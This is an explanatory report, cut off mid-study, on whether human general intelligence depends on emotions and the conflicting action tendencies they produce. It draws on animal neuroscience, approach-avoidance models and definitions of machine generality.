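# Whether human general intelligence depends on emotions and the conflicting behaviours they make available

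## What the thesis claims

Human general intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody has met before. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about how much it depends on emotion. According to one thesis, people can handle so many kinds of task because emotions prepare them for many competing behaviours, and a mind without such competing impulses could not match the human range. No author appears to defend the whole thesis. Its parts come from separate literatures, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

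Suppose a woman learns that a close friend has repeated something she told him in confidence. She is angry and wants to ring him at once. She is also fond of him and partly wants to let the matter drop. And she is afraid that a row will end the friendship, so she is tempted to avoid him for a while. She cannot do all three. She may hesitate for a day and then do something that none of these emotions alone would have led her to do, such as raising the matter quietly over lunch.

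The thesis combines four claims about cases like hers:

1. Preparation: emotions make a person ready to behave in particular ways.
2. Conflict: these readinesses often pull against one another.
3. Breadth: the conflict, and the settling of it, widen the range of things a person can do.
4. Necessity: a mind without such drives would be narrower.

The claims about preparation and conflict have the most direct support. In *Impulsive action*, Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014) describe emotions as changes in a person's readiness to act. They observe that fear of retaliation or of losing affection often holds anger back, which is close to the woman's position. They also cite a diary study in which 31% of reported emotions were cases of several emotions at once. That figure may be low because the study did not probe extensively for mixed emotions. It also doesn't measure how often emotions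 conflict, since emotions that occur together can reinforce each other, as when someone finds another person both clever and beautiful.

Explaining the breadth of human intelligence is a bigger step. Frijda and colleagues come close to it when they argue that control of one impulse by another concern "expands the range of acceptable action options". Their examples are a prisoner who endures torture so as not to betray a comrade and an addict who bears the pains of abstention. Someone who cared only about the pain could only give in. But these are choices within a single predicament, and explaining how people learn algebra or navigation takes further argument. *Emotional Theory of Rationality* (2019) offers a different explanation of breadth, in which an inborn emotional system supplies general-purpose responses to events for which an animal has no effective response of its own, such as an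 attack at an unexpected moment. This explanation doesn't require emotions to conflict. If it is right, emotions widen what people can do, and the competition between them may be only a drawback.

The necessity claim concerns every possible mind, so it does not follow from facts about people. Minai (2025) defends it directly in *Position Paper*. He counts emotions among the internal drives of animals, along with hunger, thirst and curiosity, and argues that an agent with no curiosity, no sense of self-preservation and no goals of its own could not succeed in a hazardous and changing world. Gros (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in *Emotional control*, based on the scarcity of time, information and computing power. The philosopher Aaron Sloman denies that anything intelligent must have emotions. All three could accept that emotions help people and still disagree about whether an engineer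 could produce the same range of behaviours without them.

### Emotion, feeling and drive

Researchers have never agreed on what an emotion is. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* (2017) uses a review of 92 definitions to describe a fairly broad consensus that emotions can bring pleasure or displeasure and raise or lower arousal, and that they affect perception and thought, change the body, and motivate behaviour that is often but not always adaptive. *A Call for Conceptual Clarity* (2025) finds that the lack of an agreed definition still makes scientific communication almost impossible.

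In this report, affect means the family of states, including emotions, moods and bodily feelings, that register things as good or bad for whoever has them. The affective system is the parts of the brain and body that produce affect and change behaviour accordingly. An emotion is an episode of affect that is triggered when a person perceives, remembers or imagines something that matters to her, and in which her body, attention and readiness to act all change.

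A feeling is the conscious experience that may accompany such an episode. In *The nature of feelings*, Damasio and Carvalho (2013) distinguish the two with the example of someone who sees a bear. The faster heartbeat, the release of adrenaline and the fearful face are part of the emotion. The feeling is the experience of those bodily changes, which can happen without it. They hypothesise that feelings spread in evolution because they force an animal to attend to its condition and help it learn what caused it, which makes its behaviour more flexible. If they are right, feeling itself adds to breadth. But they also point out that bodies detect and correct many disturbances without any feeling.

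A drive is a standing internal push towards a kind of outcome, such as food, safety or company. Damasio and Carvalho use the word a little differently, for an inborn programme of actions that serves a basic need. In thirst, for example, the blood becomes too concentrated, the mouth dries and the body loses less water as urine. Their usage also covers much more than hunger and thirst, including exploration, play, care of the young and attachment to mates.

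An action tendency is a readiness to behave in a certain way, such as to flee or to approach. People do not always act on this readiness, so action tendencies are hard to observe. *Toward a Theory of Emotions in Competitive Sports* (2021) concludes for this reason that they can hardly be measured directly in sport. In the example of the betrayed confidence, the woman's standing wish for company is a drive, her anger is an emotion, the heat she notices in her face is part of the feeling, and the urge to ring her friend is an action tendency. Her repertoire is the set of behaviours she is able and ready to produce, and action selection is the process that determines which of them she carries out.

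The claim that emotions prepare behaviour is more substantial under some definitions of emotion than others. Frijda and colleagues treat a change in action readiness as the key feature of an emotion, and Damasio and Carvalho define an emotion as a programme of actions. On either view, it is nearly true by definition that emotions prepare behaviour, and the open question is how many different behaviours one emotion prepares. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, instead defines emotions as states elicited by rewards and punishers, and reserves motivation for states in which an animal is still seeking a reward or avoiding a punisher. Under that definition, researchers have to show by experiment that an emotion prepares any behaviour at all.

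### Reward, value functions and language models

Artificial systems are the obvious place to test the claim that emotions are necessary, since engineers can build a learner without them. Three machine learning terms come up repeatedly.

Reward is a number that measures how well a learner has just done. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The number may represent a win or a loss in a game, or something physical. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes iCub robots with battery sensors that move more cautiously as their power runs down. The caution arises because an empty battery threatens the task, not because a programmer gave the robots a state labelled "anxiety".

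A value function is a learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* (2021) describes the value function in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Given a position on the board, this function estimates the probability of winning. The reward for winning arrives only when the game is over, but the estimate is available at every move, so the program can use it to choose between moves whose results lie far ahead.

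Engineers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers of conversational systems commonly add a stage in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind that people prefer. Reward therefore plays a part in training many language models, although the basic training contains nothing much like hunger or fear. Minai calls such models passive and contrasts them with animals on this point.

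### Three measures of generality

Generality is the range of tasks, including new ones, that an agent can learn or perform. Some researchers doubt that even human intelligence is general in any strict sense. Researchers who try to measure generality measure quite different things, so the meaning of the thesis depends on the measure.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists express this shared variation as a statistical factor called the general factor, or g. Because g compares people with one another, the thesis in terms of g would be that people in whom emotions ready fewer competing behaviours should do worse on most tests. Ordinary test scores could hardly confirm the larger claim that general intelligence depends on emotions, because nearly everyone who takes the tests has emotions. There is also doubt about whether g is a real cause.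 Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, recount the criticism that factor analysis, the method used to derive g, cannot rule out other causal structures that would yield the same results. If g is only shorthand for a set of correlations, there may be no single capacity for emotions to support.

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure for any agent at all, living or artificial. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises it as performance across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. In symbols:

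Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

The formula has no term for how an agent works internally, so two agents that collect the same reward in every environment get the same score, even if one wavers between fear and affection and the other calculates. For the thesis to be true on this measure, competing drives would have to bring in more reward across more environments than any rival design with the same limits on time and computing. The environment also sets the reward, so an agent gains nothing by working out for itself what is worth doing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues group this measure with others that treat intelligence as a means to whatever goals an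 agent has. They contrast these with a conception in which judging which goals are worth pursuing is itself part of intelligence. Anyone who thinks emotions matter mainly because they help people choose goals will need that wider conception.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills from little experience. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles that each come with a few worked examples. He limits the relevant tasks to those that fit within human experience. On this definition, the thesis would be true only if emotions helped people master unfamiliar tasks from fewer examples. Damasio and Carvalho's proposal that feelings assist learning lends this some support, though they mean an animal learning what upsets its bodily balance and what restores it. Chollet's definition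 also takes account of how much a system knows before it starts. Inborn reactions might help a system handle many kinds of emergency, and so raise its score on a measure like Legg and Hutter's, without making it a more efficient learner.

A definition can also settle the question in advance. Minai defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment, in almost any situation, "on its own behalf". Only an agent with interests can act on its own behalf, so this definition already requires drives. Critics who ask whether a machine without drives could do any task its users set are asking about a different ability. Minai answers them by arguing that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would have to find its own sub-goals when something unexpected happened, and would be worse than useless if it kept stopping for instructions. Experience with machines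 can support or weaken that argument.

### Kinds of dependence

The word "depends" is ambiguous as well. The dependence may be historical, meaning that emotions shaped how human intelligence evolved. Emotions might have been necessary for human intelligence to develop without being necessary for it to work now. Damasio and Carvalho's evolutionary account of feelings supports this kind of dependence most directly. A machine that was intelligent without emotions would not refute it, because machines have a different history.

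Causal dependence means that intelligence works worse without emotions. Experiments and medical cases are most informative about this kind of dependence. If people lost much of their capacity for emotion but still learned and did as wide a range of things as before, that would count heavily against causal dependence. If their range shrank, researchers would still have to show that the loss of emotion caused this, rather than other damage that came with it.

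On the constitutive reading, emotions are part of what general intelligence is, so a system without them would lack general intelligence however well it performed. Minai's definition comes close to this where drives are concerned. By contrast, *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) defines a general agent as one that can work appropriately on a broad range of goals, and separately defines beings with feelings, meaning sensations that "truly matter" to them. So one can at least describe generality without mentioning affect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a fair objection to settling the matter by definition in either direction, since whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question. Evidence about the causal reading could therefore do the most to support or weaken the thesis.

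The thesis can draw on only one case because, as Bakshi puts it, human intelligence is the only instance of general intelligence available for study. We cannot tell from this case alone which human features, such as emotions, lungs or childhoods, any general intelligence would require and which are accidents of our descent.

The necessity claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a general mind needs the human repertoire of emotions, including something recognisable as anger, shame and affection. In the weak version, it needs only a functional equivalent, a mechanism that does the same job as an emotion without sharing its biology or being felt. Most people who recommend emotions for machines want only a functional equivalent. Li and colleagues, for instance, define artificial emotion as emotion states built into a system's internal representations and decisions, and add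 that this does not directly imply that the system feels anything.

The weak version is more plausible, but it can easily become trivial. Li and colleagues report AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that machine emotions correspond to internal cost signals together with a trainable component that anticipates outcomes. Read generously, this view would make AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning a simple emotion, yet the same survey gives AlphaGo as an example of a system with no emotional mechanisms. If every estimate of future reward is a functional equivalent of emotion, almost any reinforcement learner with a value function has "emotions", and the claim that they are necessary for generality has very little content. The weak version is substantive only if the equivalent must do what the other three claims attribute to emotions in people: make several behaviours ready at once, let them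 compete, and leave the agent able to do more as a result.

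## How one emotion readies several behaviours

Toronchuk and Ellis (2013), in *Affective Neuronal Selection*, distinguish emotions from startles by their timing and flexibility. A startle, such as jumping at a loud bang, closely follows its trigger and produces much the same movement each time, so it could hardly account for a wide repertoire of behaviour. An emotion can begin before the event it concerns and outlast it, and the behaviour it produces varies with the context, the trigger and the animal's past experience.

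### From event to readiness

Psychologists often describe an emotion as a sequence. The woman whose friend repeated her secret first appraises what the event means for her, judging that he has harmed her and could have kept quiet. She would probably be less angry if she found out that someone had tricked him. Her heart beats faster and her face grows hot. Her attention narrows to the friend, and she rereads his messages and loses track of her work. She also becomes ready to act against him.

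These stages overlap, and the appraisal can be very crude. In fear conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone and then shocks an animal's feet, until the tone alone produces the response to the shock. *Basic emotions and adaptation. A computational and evolutionary model* (Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues, 2017) describes the route through the brain. Signals from the ear pass through the thalamus, a relay for the senses, and reach the lateral nucleus of the amygdala both directly and through the cortex. The lateral nucleus connects to the central nucleus, which signals to the hypothalamus and brainstem. The animal freezes, its heart rate and blood pressure change, and it releases hormones. All this can start before any elaborate thinking. Appraisal here is little more than detecting a danger signal, while judging that a friend has broken an obligation takes much more knowledge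 about people.

Nico Frijda's later work with Ridderinkhof and Rietveld makes changed readiness the key feature of an emotion. He had earlier identified action tendencies by their aims rather than by particular movements. The aim in anger is roughly to remove an obstruction or make someone stop, and the aim in fear is to gain distance or protection. Many movements can serve one aim. The woman could shout at her friend, send him a cold message, refuse to speak to him or tell other people what he did, and a frightened animal can run, hide or keep still. So one emotion can ready several behaviours without the brain storing a list of them. But the number of behaviours then depends on how good the person is at finding ways to achieve the aim, and much of that is ordinary reasoning about what would work.

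The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think of the mind as a collection of specialised programs that can interfere with one another. An emotion is a program that coordinates the others, or a "superordinate" program, in the phrase Toronchuk and Ellis take from them. Natural selection built each one for a kind of situation that kept recurring among our ancestors. Pacella and colleagues give the example of being alone at night, which activates a circuit for detecting threats. A person in that state notices a rustle she would ignore by day. She may stop feeling hungry and start thinking about where to hide. On this view, fear produces all these changes at once, including the readiness to run. Because the emotion alters what a person perceives and wants, it affects many more behaviours than a change in the muscles would.

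However, one can easily invent an ancestral situation for almost any emotion. Toronchuk and Ellis, who are sympathetic to this approach, accept that a speculative evolutionary story is not enough. They also want evidence of distinct brain circuitry and of related systems in other vertebrates.

Pacella and colleagues tested whether selection could produce a program of this kind in simulated robots. Each robot met a series of identical objects and could keep, discard or ignore each one. A wrong choice brought a simulated shock that shortened the robot's life. A robot could tell a safe environment from a dangerous one only by its record of recent "sensations". Over many generations, the robots evolved to sample their surroundings first and then switch to a suitable pattern of behaviour. A fear-like internal state can therefore evolve and change how an agent treats the same object. But the experimenters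 had supplied the sensation inputs and the three possible actions, so the robots evolved a better way of choosing among those actions.

### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp looked for emotional programs in the brain and described seven primary systems, mostly below the cortex. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. The table draws on Toronchuk and Ellis's list of functions and adds typical behaviours.

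| System | What it serves | Typical behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Finding what the animal needs and learning what leads to it | Exploring, foraging |
| RAGE | Defending the body, resources and companions; escaping restraint | Threatening, biting, struggling |
| FEAR | Avoiding injury | Freezing, fleeing |
| LUST | Reproduction | Courting, mating |
| CARE | Looking after others, especially offspring | Feeding, protecting |
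| PANIC | Keeping vulnerable animals close to those they depend on | Calling when separated, seeking contact |
| PLAY | Forming bonds and practising physical and social skills | Chasing, play-fighting |

SEEKING is special because the other systems feed into it. Toronchuk and Ellis extend it to deliberate human aims. In their view, wanting a particular job or house gets its emotional force from the same system that drives an animal to look for food. They also propose adding two systems to Panksepp's list. One is disgust, which originally protected animals against infection and poisons. The other is a system for power and rank, which researchers have studied in animals as distant from us as fish and crayfish.

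The exact number of systems matters less to the thesis than the fact that rats have all seven of Panksepp's. Rats can learn a maze but not algebra or chemistry. The primary systems may be necessary for the human range of behaviour, but something else must explain why ours is so much wider than a rat's. Toronchuk and Ellis point to what they call secondary emotions, which arise when primary systems interact with thinking in the neocortex, the large outer part of the mammalian brain. On their view, the extra breadth depends on this interaction and would be difficult to credit to emotion alone.

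Much of Panksepp's evidence came from stimulating animals' brains. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain that also helps control hunger and thirst, can make rats, cats and monkeys attack. Panksepp emphasised that animals will also work to turn the current on at some sites and off at others. He took this to mean that the stimulation feels good or bad to them and doesn't only trigger movement.

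Researchers have had trouble matching sites in the hypothalamus to behaviours, though. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* (Falkner and Lin, 2014) reports that early experimenters could get radically different behaviours from the same electrode tip by changing the strength, duration or frequency of the current, or the animal's surroundings. These experimenters concluded that there was no fixed link between a place in the hypothalamus and a behaviour. Smaller electrodes later gave more predictable results, but a single site still often yielded several behaviours as the current changed. Because current also excites nerve fibres passing through a site, researchers could not tell whether one group of cells readied several behaviours or the current was reaching several groups.

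### Attack and mounting in mice

Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, used optogenetics to avoid stimulating passing nerve fibres. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in the VMHvl, a part of the hypothalamus less than a millimetre long in mice, and then made those neurons fire by shining blue light through an implanted optical fibre.

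Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but with the light on, 11 of 16 males attacked them within four or five seconds, and 9 of those 11 attacked again in a second session. The light caused no obvious change in eight comparison animals with few or no light-sensitive cells. Two of eight stimulated mice attacked an inflated glove when it lay still, and six of eight attacked it when it moved. In mice whose light-sensitive cells lay largely in neighbouring parts of the same structure, the light produced freezing and flight instead.

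The team also silenced neurons in the VMHvl by giving them a channel that blocks firing in the presence of a drug. In 33 mice, the drug shortened fights and delayed the first attack, and a quarter of the mice did not attack at all. It did not change their mounting of females. Eight days later, their aggression had returned to its earlier level. These neurons therefore contribute to natural aggression as well as to artificially induced aggression.

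Recordings from 104 neurons in five mice showed some overlap between the neurons active in fighting and those active in mating. Of the 53 neurons that became more active in at least one social encounter, 25 responded to both males and females. But most of this overlap occurred while the mouse was investigating the newcomer, and it shrank as the encounter progressed to attack or copulation. Stimulation in this study produced attack but never mounting.

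Mounting appeared three years later, when Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons*, restricted the stimulation to VMHvl neurons that carry a receptor for oestrogen. Strong light made males attack, while weaker light made them sniff, closely investigate and mount mice of either sex. Caltech, where the team worked, reported at the time that gradually turning up the light could switch a single animal from mounting to attack during one encounter. Stronger light activated more neurons and increased the average activity of each, so the switch might depend on how strongly the same cells fired or on which additional cells became active.

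Later work from the same laboratory casts doubt on the earlier impression that one small population of neurons could ready a mouse for either sex or violence. Karigo, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct hypothalamic control of same- and opposite-sex mounting behaviour in mice*, compared males mounting females with males mounting other males. The movements were so alike that a computer classifier using the mice's posture told the two apart only 63% of the time. The sounds differed more clearly. Males sing to females at a pitch too high for people to hear, but they seldom sing to males they mount. Mounting a male also usually ends in a fight.

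Weak stimulation of the VMHvl, part of the hypothalamus, produced mounting without song. Caltech's *love and hate in the mouse brain* describes how a male courting a female stopped singing and began to mount her aggressively when researchers stimulated this region. Stimulating another part of the hypothalamus, the medial preoptic area, made a male in the middle of a fight stop, sing and try to mate with his opponent. Two of ten recorded mice did sing while mounting males, and in both, the balance of activity between the two regions resembled the usual pattern with females. Karigo and colleagues infer that this balance reflects the mouse's motive, not just the other animal's sex.

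If this reinterpretation is right, weak stimulation of the VMHvl produces a milder form of the same aggressive state that strong stimulation produces. This would be better support than the original interpretation gave for the claim that one emotion prepares an animal for several behaviours, because a single emotion-like state would underlie investigation, dominance mounting and attack. The same experiments show that one movement can serve two different motives, so the number of different movements an animal makes is a poor guide to how many emotions it has.

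The aggressive state also adapts to the animal's situation. Falkner and Lin report that stimulated rats leap at an opponent that rears up but grapple with one that has lost its balance. Stimulated mice often break off an attack when the other animal has its back to a wall, and a stimulated mouse alone in its cage does little except move about slightly. Falkner and Lin suggest that stimulation raises the motivation to attack, while downstream brain areas organise the movements. This is close to Frijda's idea that a readiness to act has an aim but leaves the means open.

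The animal's circumstances also matter. In *Social Control of Hypothalamus-Mediated Male Aggression*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2017) could trigger aggression in males that lived alone, whatever the social context. They could also trigger it in males that lived in groups and entered another mouse's territory, once they had disabled those males' ability to sense pheromones. Mating made attacks harder to trigger. Lin and colleagues found that light that provoked attacks on females in over 80% of trials before mounting often failed during copulation, although light four times as strong still worked in five of seven males. Results in females conflict. Stimulation by Lee and colleagues made females mount but not attack, while Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues later provoked attacks by activating the same type of cell.

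Fruit flies have a comparable arrangement, but with the order reversed. *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression* (2015) describes a group of only eight to ten neurons. Mild stimulation of these neurons promoted fighting, while stronger stimulation produced wing extension, a courtship display. The fighting resumed afterwards, and the aggressive state could last for minutes. Anderson, in *Circuit modules linking internal states and social behaviour in flies and mice* (2016), notes the parallel with mice but says it may be superficial.

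These experiments are the strongest causal evidence that one emotion prepares several behaviours, but they cover a narrow range of behaviour. Sniffing, mounting and biting are innate in mice, and the light did not produce any behaviour new to the species. The stimulation was also artificial. Natural activity in the VMHvl rises and falls during an encounter, which light pulses at a steady rate are unlikely to reproduce.

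### If emotions are constructed

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that emotions such as anger and fear are inborn programs. In her theory of constructed emotion, as Pacella and colleagues summarise it, the brain constantly uses similar past experiences to predict what its sensations mean. The prediction places the sensations under a concept, such as anger, which comes with a plan of action. When a prediction is wrong, the brain uses the error to correct its model. On this account, the woman's racing heart does not in itself make her state anger. Her brain interprets it using what she has learned from her family, stories and earlier quarrels about what betrayal is and what people do about it. A person with different concepts might feel the same racing heart as worry and be ready to act quite differently.

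Barrett's main evidence is that measurements of heart rate, facial expressions and brain activity differ a good deal from one case of anger to another and overlap with those for fear. Different patterns of neural activity can underlie the same emotion in different people, or in one person on different occasions. If each emotion had a fixed signature in the body or brain, researchers should have found it more easily.

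Panksepp's supporters can accept much of this. Toronchuk and Ellis expect each system to have a distinctive pattern of pathways that overlaps with the others, rather than its own piece of the brain, and coarse measurements could easily miss such a pattern. Their stronger reply is that some emotional reactions survive without the cortex, which the theory of constructed emotion requires to interpret every episode. Rats whose forebrains have been disconnected still show signs of liking, and so do infants born without most of the upper brain. In the 1920s, experimenters disconnected cats' forebrains but left the hypothalamus joined to the structures below it, and the cats hissed and struck out unprovoked. They did neither when the cut lay behind the hypothalamus. Mammals also show basic fear responses before they have experienced pain or danger, which is hard to explain if fear has to be learned.

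Barrett's side answers that the experimenters themselves called the cats' behaviour *sham* rage, and that a circuit for attacking is not obviously the same as anger. A soldier can attack without being angry, and most angry people do not attack anyone. So the two sides disagree partly about what the word "anger" refers to. Panksepp uses it for the state that the circuit produces, and Barrett for a human episode that may or may not involve that circuit. The mouse experiments cannot settle this, because they show what a circuit can make a mouse do and very little about what happens in a person who says she is angry. But they do make it hard to believe that the brain has no inborn machinery for readying groups of related behaviours.

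If Barrett is right, an emotion such as anger would have no inborn repertoire of behaviours. Its repertoire would be whatever a person had learned to do and to want in situations they recognise as calling for anger. It would differ between people and cultures, and it would grow with experience.

The preparation claim could still hold despite this, since the concept still brings an action plan with it. The explanation of breadth would be harder to defend, because learning fine distinctions between, say, resentment, disappointment and indignation takes memory, language and an understanding of other people. A person who has learned them may well have more responses to choose from, but largely because of the general intelligence that the thesis is meant to explain. A middle position is that inborn systems supply a handful of basic tendencies and learned concepts multiply the ways of acting on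 them. This fits the animal evidence and the human variability better than either extreme, but it still attributes much of human breadth to learning.

### Emotion as feedback

Barrett and Panksepp both assume that emotions prepare people to act in their current situation. In *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) argue that conscious emotions seldom cause behaviour directly and mostly prompt people to reflect on what has happened and learn from it. People then choose actions partly for the emotions they expect to feel as a result. Baumeister and colleagues distinguish full conscious emotions from quick, automatic feelings of liking and disliking, which they think can guide action immediately.

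Some of their support comes from experiments on sadness and helping. Sad people often help others more than people in a neutral mood do. But when experimenters convinced participants that a pill had temporarily frozen their mood, the sad ones no longer helped more. Apparently sadness had increased helping indirectly, through the expectation that helping would make them feel better.

Suppose the woman does ring her friend and shout at him, and feels guilty that night. The guilt makes her go over the conversation and think of better things she could have said, since the call is over and there is no immediate action to prepare. The next time someone lets her down, she waits a day and raises the matter over lunch. She has gained a new behaviour from an emotion that came too late to affect the original quarrel.

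This does not refute Frijda. An action tendency is only a readiness, so he can agree that people usually hold back. The mice that attacked within seconds don't refute Baumeister and colleagues either, because their claim is about conscious emotion in people, and the mice had little time to reflect after light stimulated the hypothalamus. The two accounts disagree about which effect of emotion matters more for human behaviour, and the feedback account seems the more promising explanation of its breadth. Readying a mouse to mount or bite draws on behaviours it already has, whereas reflecting on a mistake can add new ones. But the woman could learn from her guilt without feeling any rival emotion. If most of the benefit of emotions comes through such lessons, the thesis needs a separate reason to think that conflict between emotions widens what people can do.

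## How conflicting behaviours are settled

Any animal with several action tendencies needs some way of settling which one it acts on. A rat cannot run towards food and away from it at once, and a woman whose friend repeated her secret cannot both shout at him and let the matter drop. For the thesis to hold, such conflicts must also widen what people can do. Most of the research studies animals or people caught between a reward and a threat, and it explains how conflicts are settled much better than it explains any gain in ability.

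### Miller's approach-avoidance model

The American psychologist Neal Miller trained hungry rats to run down a short alley to food, then gave them an electric shock when they got there. On later trials, the rats ran part of the way and stopped (Coons, 2014, *Neal E. Miller*). The stronger the shock had been, the farther from the food they stopped.

Miller's explanation, published in 1944, was that the tendencies to approach and to avoid the food both grow as the rat gets nearer, but avoidance grows faster. Approach is stronger far from the food, so the rat moves forward until the two are equal. If it goes any closer, avoidance is stronger and it backs away.

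Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let d be the rat's distance from the food, and suppose that

approach = 10 − d

avoidance = 14 − 2d

At distance d, the rat's tendency to approach is 10 − d and its tendency to avoid is 14 − 2d. At d = 6, approach is 4 and avoidance is 2, so the rat advances. At d = 2, approach is 8 and avoidance is 10, so it retreats. The two are equal at d = 4, where the rat stops. If a stronger shock adds 2 to avoidance at every distance, then 10 − d = 16 − 2d, and the rat stops at d = 6.

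The rat hovers only because avoidance is the steeper line. If approach were steeper, the two lines could still cross at d = 4, but a rat farther away than that would retreat for good, and a closer rat would run all the way to the food.

The model also has a less obvious consequence, which the table shows with the same numbers.

| Change | Where the rat stops | Strength of avoidance there |
|---|---|---|
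| None | d = 4 | 6 |
| Avoidance rises by 2 | d = 6 | 4 |
| Avoidance falls by 2 | d = 2 | 8 |
| Approach rises by 2 | d = 2 | 10 |

A rat with less to fear goes closer to the food and is more afraid where it stops. Making it hungrier has a similar effect. Coons calls this a seeming paradox and notes that it agrees with Freud, whose ideas Miller tried to restate in terms of learning. In this example, the rat reaches the food only if avoidance falls by at least 4.

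An animal near the crossing point may move back and forth around it instead of standing still, which *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* describes as a common result. This dithering can leave a hungry animal with neither food nor safety. Real conflicts also produce behaviour that two lines on a graph cannot represent. *Neural correlates and determinants of approach–avoidance conflict in the prelimbic prefrontal cortex* reports that when rats received a signal for food together with an odour they had learned to associate with shock, they froze, kept away and cautiously investigated, and individual rats differed in how much they went on seeking food.

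Miller later extended the model to explain why people take out their anger on substitutes. Suppose the woman is too afraid of losing her friend to shout at him. Let d now measure how much another person differs from him, and keep the same two lines, except that avoidance cannot fall below zero. Approach then exceeds avoidance most at d = 7, where approach is 3 and avoidance is 0. So she is most likely to snap at somebody moderately like him, such as his brother. Coons reports that three studies in 1952 supported predictions of this kind.

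Miller called this displacement, but ethologists, who study animal behaviour, use "displacement activity" for something different. A bird that is about equally ready to attack a rival and to flee may start preening or pecking at the ground. The conflict does bring out behaviour that neither tendency would have produced alone, but the bird could already preen, and preening does nothing about the rival.

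### Stopping to assess the danger

The psychologists Jeffrey Gray and Neil McNaughton proposed that the brain has a separate system for dealing with conflicts, the behavioural inhibition system. In their theory, one system moves an animal towards rewards and another produces fighting, fleeing and freezing. According to *The reinforcement sensitivity theory affects questionnaire (RST-AQ)*, when both are active, the behavioural inhibition system halts the conflicting behaviours, begins to assess the risk, and searches memory and the surroundings for ways to resolve the conflict. The animal then approaches if the reward outweighs the threat, and keeps away if the threat is greater. The behavioural inhibition system also deals with conflicts between two attractive options or two unpleasant ones.

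During the halt, the animal becomes more aroused and pays more attention to anything new. Gray and McNaughton identified anxiety with the activity of this system, in a passage that *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* quotes. *Hippocampal NMDA receptors and anxiety* explains that fear gets an animal out of a danger that is present, while anxiety in this sense limits its entry into places that might be dangerous. A mouse running from a cat is afraid, while a mouse that smells a cat near some food and creeps along the wall towards the food is anxious.

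The best evidence that the two are separate comes from damage to the septum and the hippocampus, neighbouring structures that Gray placed at the centre of the system. According to *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, animals with such damage are worse at holding back from an action that brings punishment, but often better at acting to escape a threat. The damage affects learned fear less clearly. Drugs that relieve anxiety produce much the same pattern.

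This theory supports the thesis in a way that Miller's model does not, because an animal that stops to gather information may make a better choice than either of its impulses would have led to. The woman who hesitates for a day might remember that her friend takes criticism well in private, and so think of discussing it over lunch. But the theory doesn't predict that the search will usually turn up a new option. In the standard case, the animal ends up either approaching or avoiding, both of which it was already prepared to do. Novel and unexpected events also activate the system, so surprise could cause the same pause in an agent without rival drives.

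The pause can also go on too long or end the same way every time. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* describes how anxiety disorders bias people towards avoidance, which makes the disorders more persistent. Another of Miller's experiments suggests why. He shocked rats in the white half of a box until they learned to run through a door into the black half. Later he put them in the white half with the door closed and gave no shocks. The rats still showed signs of fear. When they happened to turn a small wheel that opened the door, the drop in fear rewarded them, and they quickly learned to turn it again. Someone who leaves a party because she is anxious gets a similar reward, and never finds out whether staying would have been all right.

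### The hippocampus in human conflicts

*Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2014) turned the rat experiments into a computer game. Players moved around a grid collecting tokens worth money while a predator slept in one corner, and the opposite corner was safe. If the predator woke and caught them, they lost all their tokens from that round. The colour of the frame showed which of three predators they faced, and the chance of being caught was 20%, 50% or 80% depending on the predator.

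Three groups of healthy volunteers (68 people) kept farther from the more dangerous predators. They also adjusted more to the danger as a round went on and they had more tokens to lose. In brain scans of 19 of them, the front part of the left hippocampus was more active when the threat was greater.

Scans alone cannot show that the hippocampus causes the caution, so the team also tested seven patients with epilepsy and scarring of the hippocampus. Compared with 12 healthy people of similar age, the patients spent less time in or near the safe corner, and the gap widened as rounds went on. When the predator woke, it caught the patients 96% of the time, against 72% for the healthy group. But the patients had collected many more tokens before it woke, which partly offset their losses. They earned 2.1 on average against 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few people,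 the study could easily have missed a real disadvantage. All the patients were also taking epilepsy medication, which might have reduced their anxiety.

Poor navigation could also have explained the results, because the hippocampus helps people find their way around and the game involved moving through a space. Bach and colleagues found no sign that it did. *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* (Le Duc, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used a task without navigation. Eight people with hippocampal damage and 25 without it learned which pictures won points and which lost them, then chose whether to approach or avoid pairs of these pictures. Approaching a pair with one good and one bad picture was equally likely to win or lose points.

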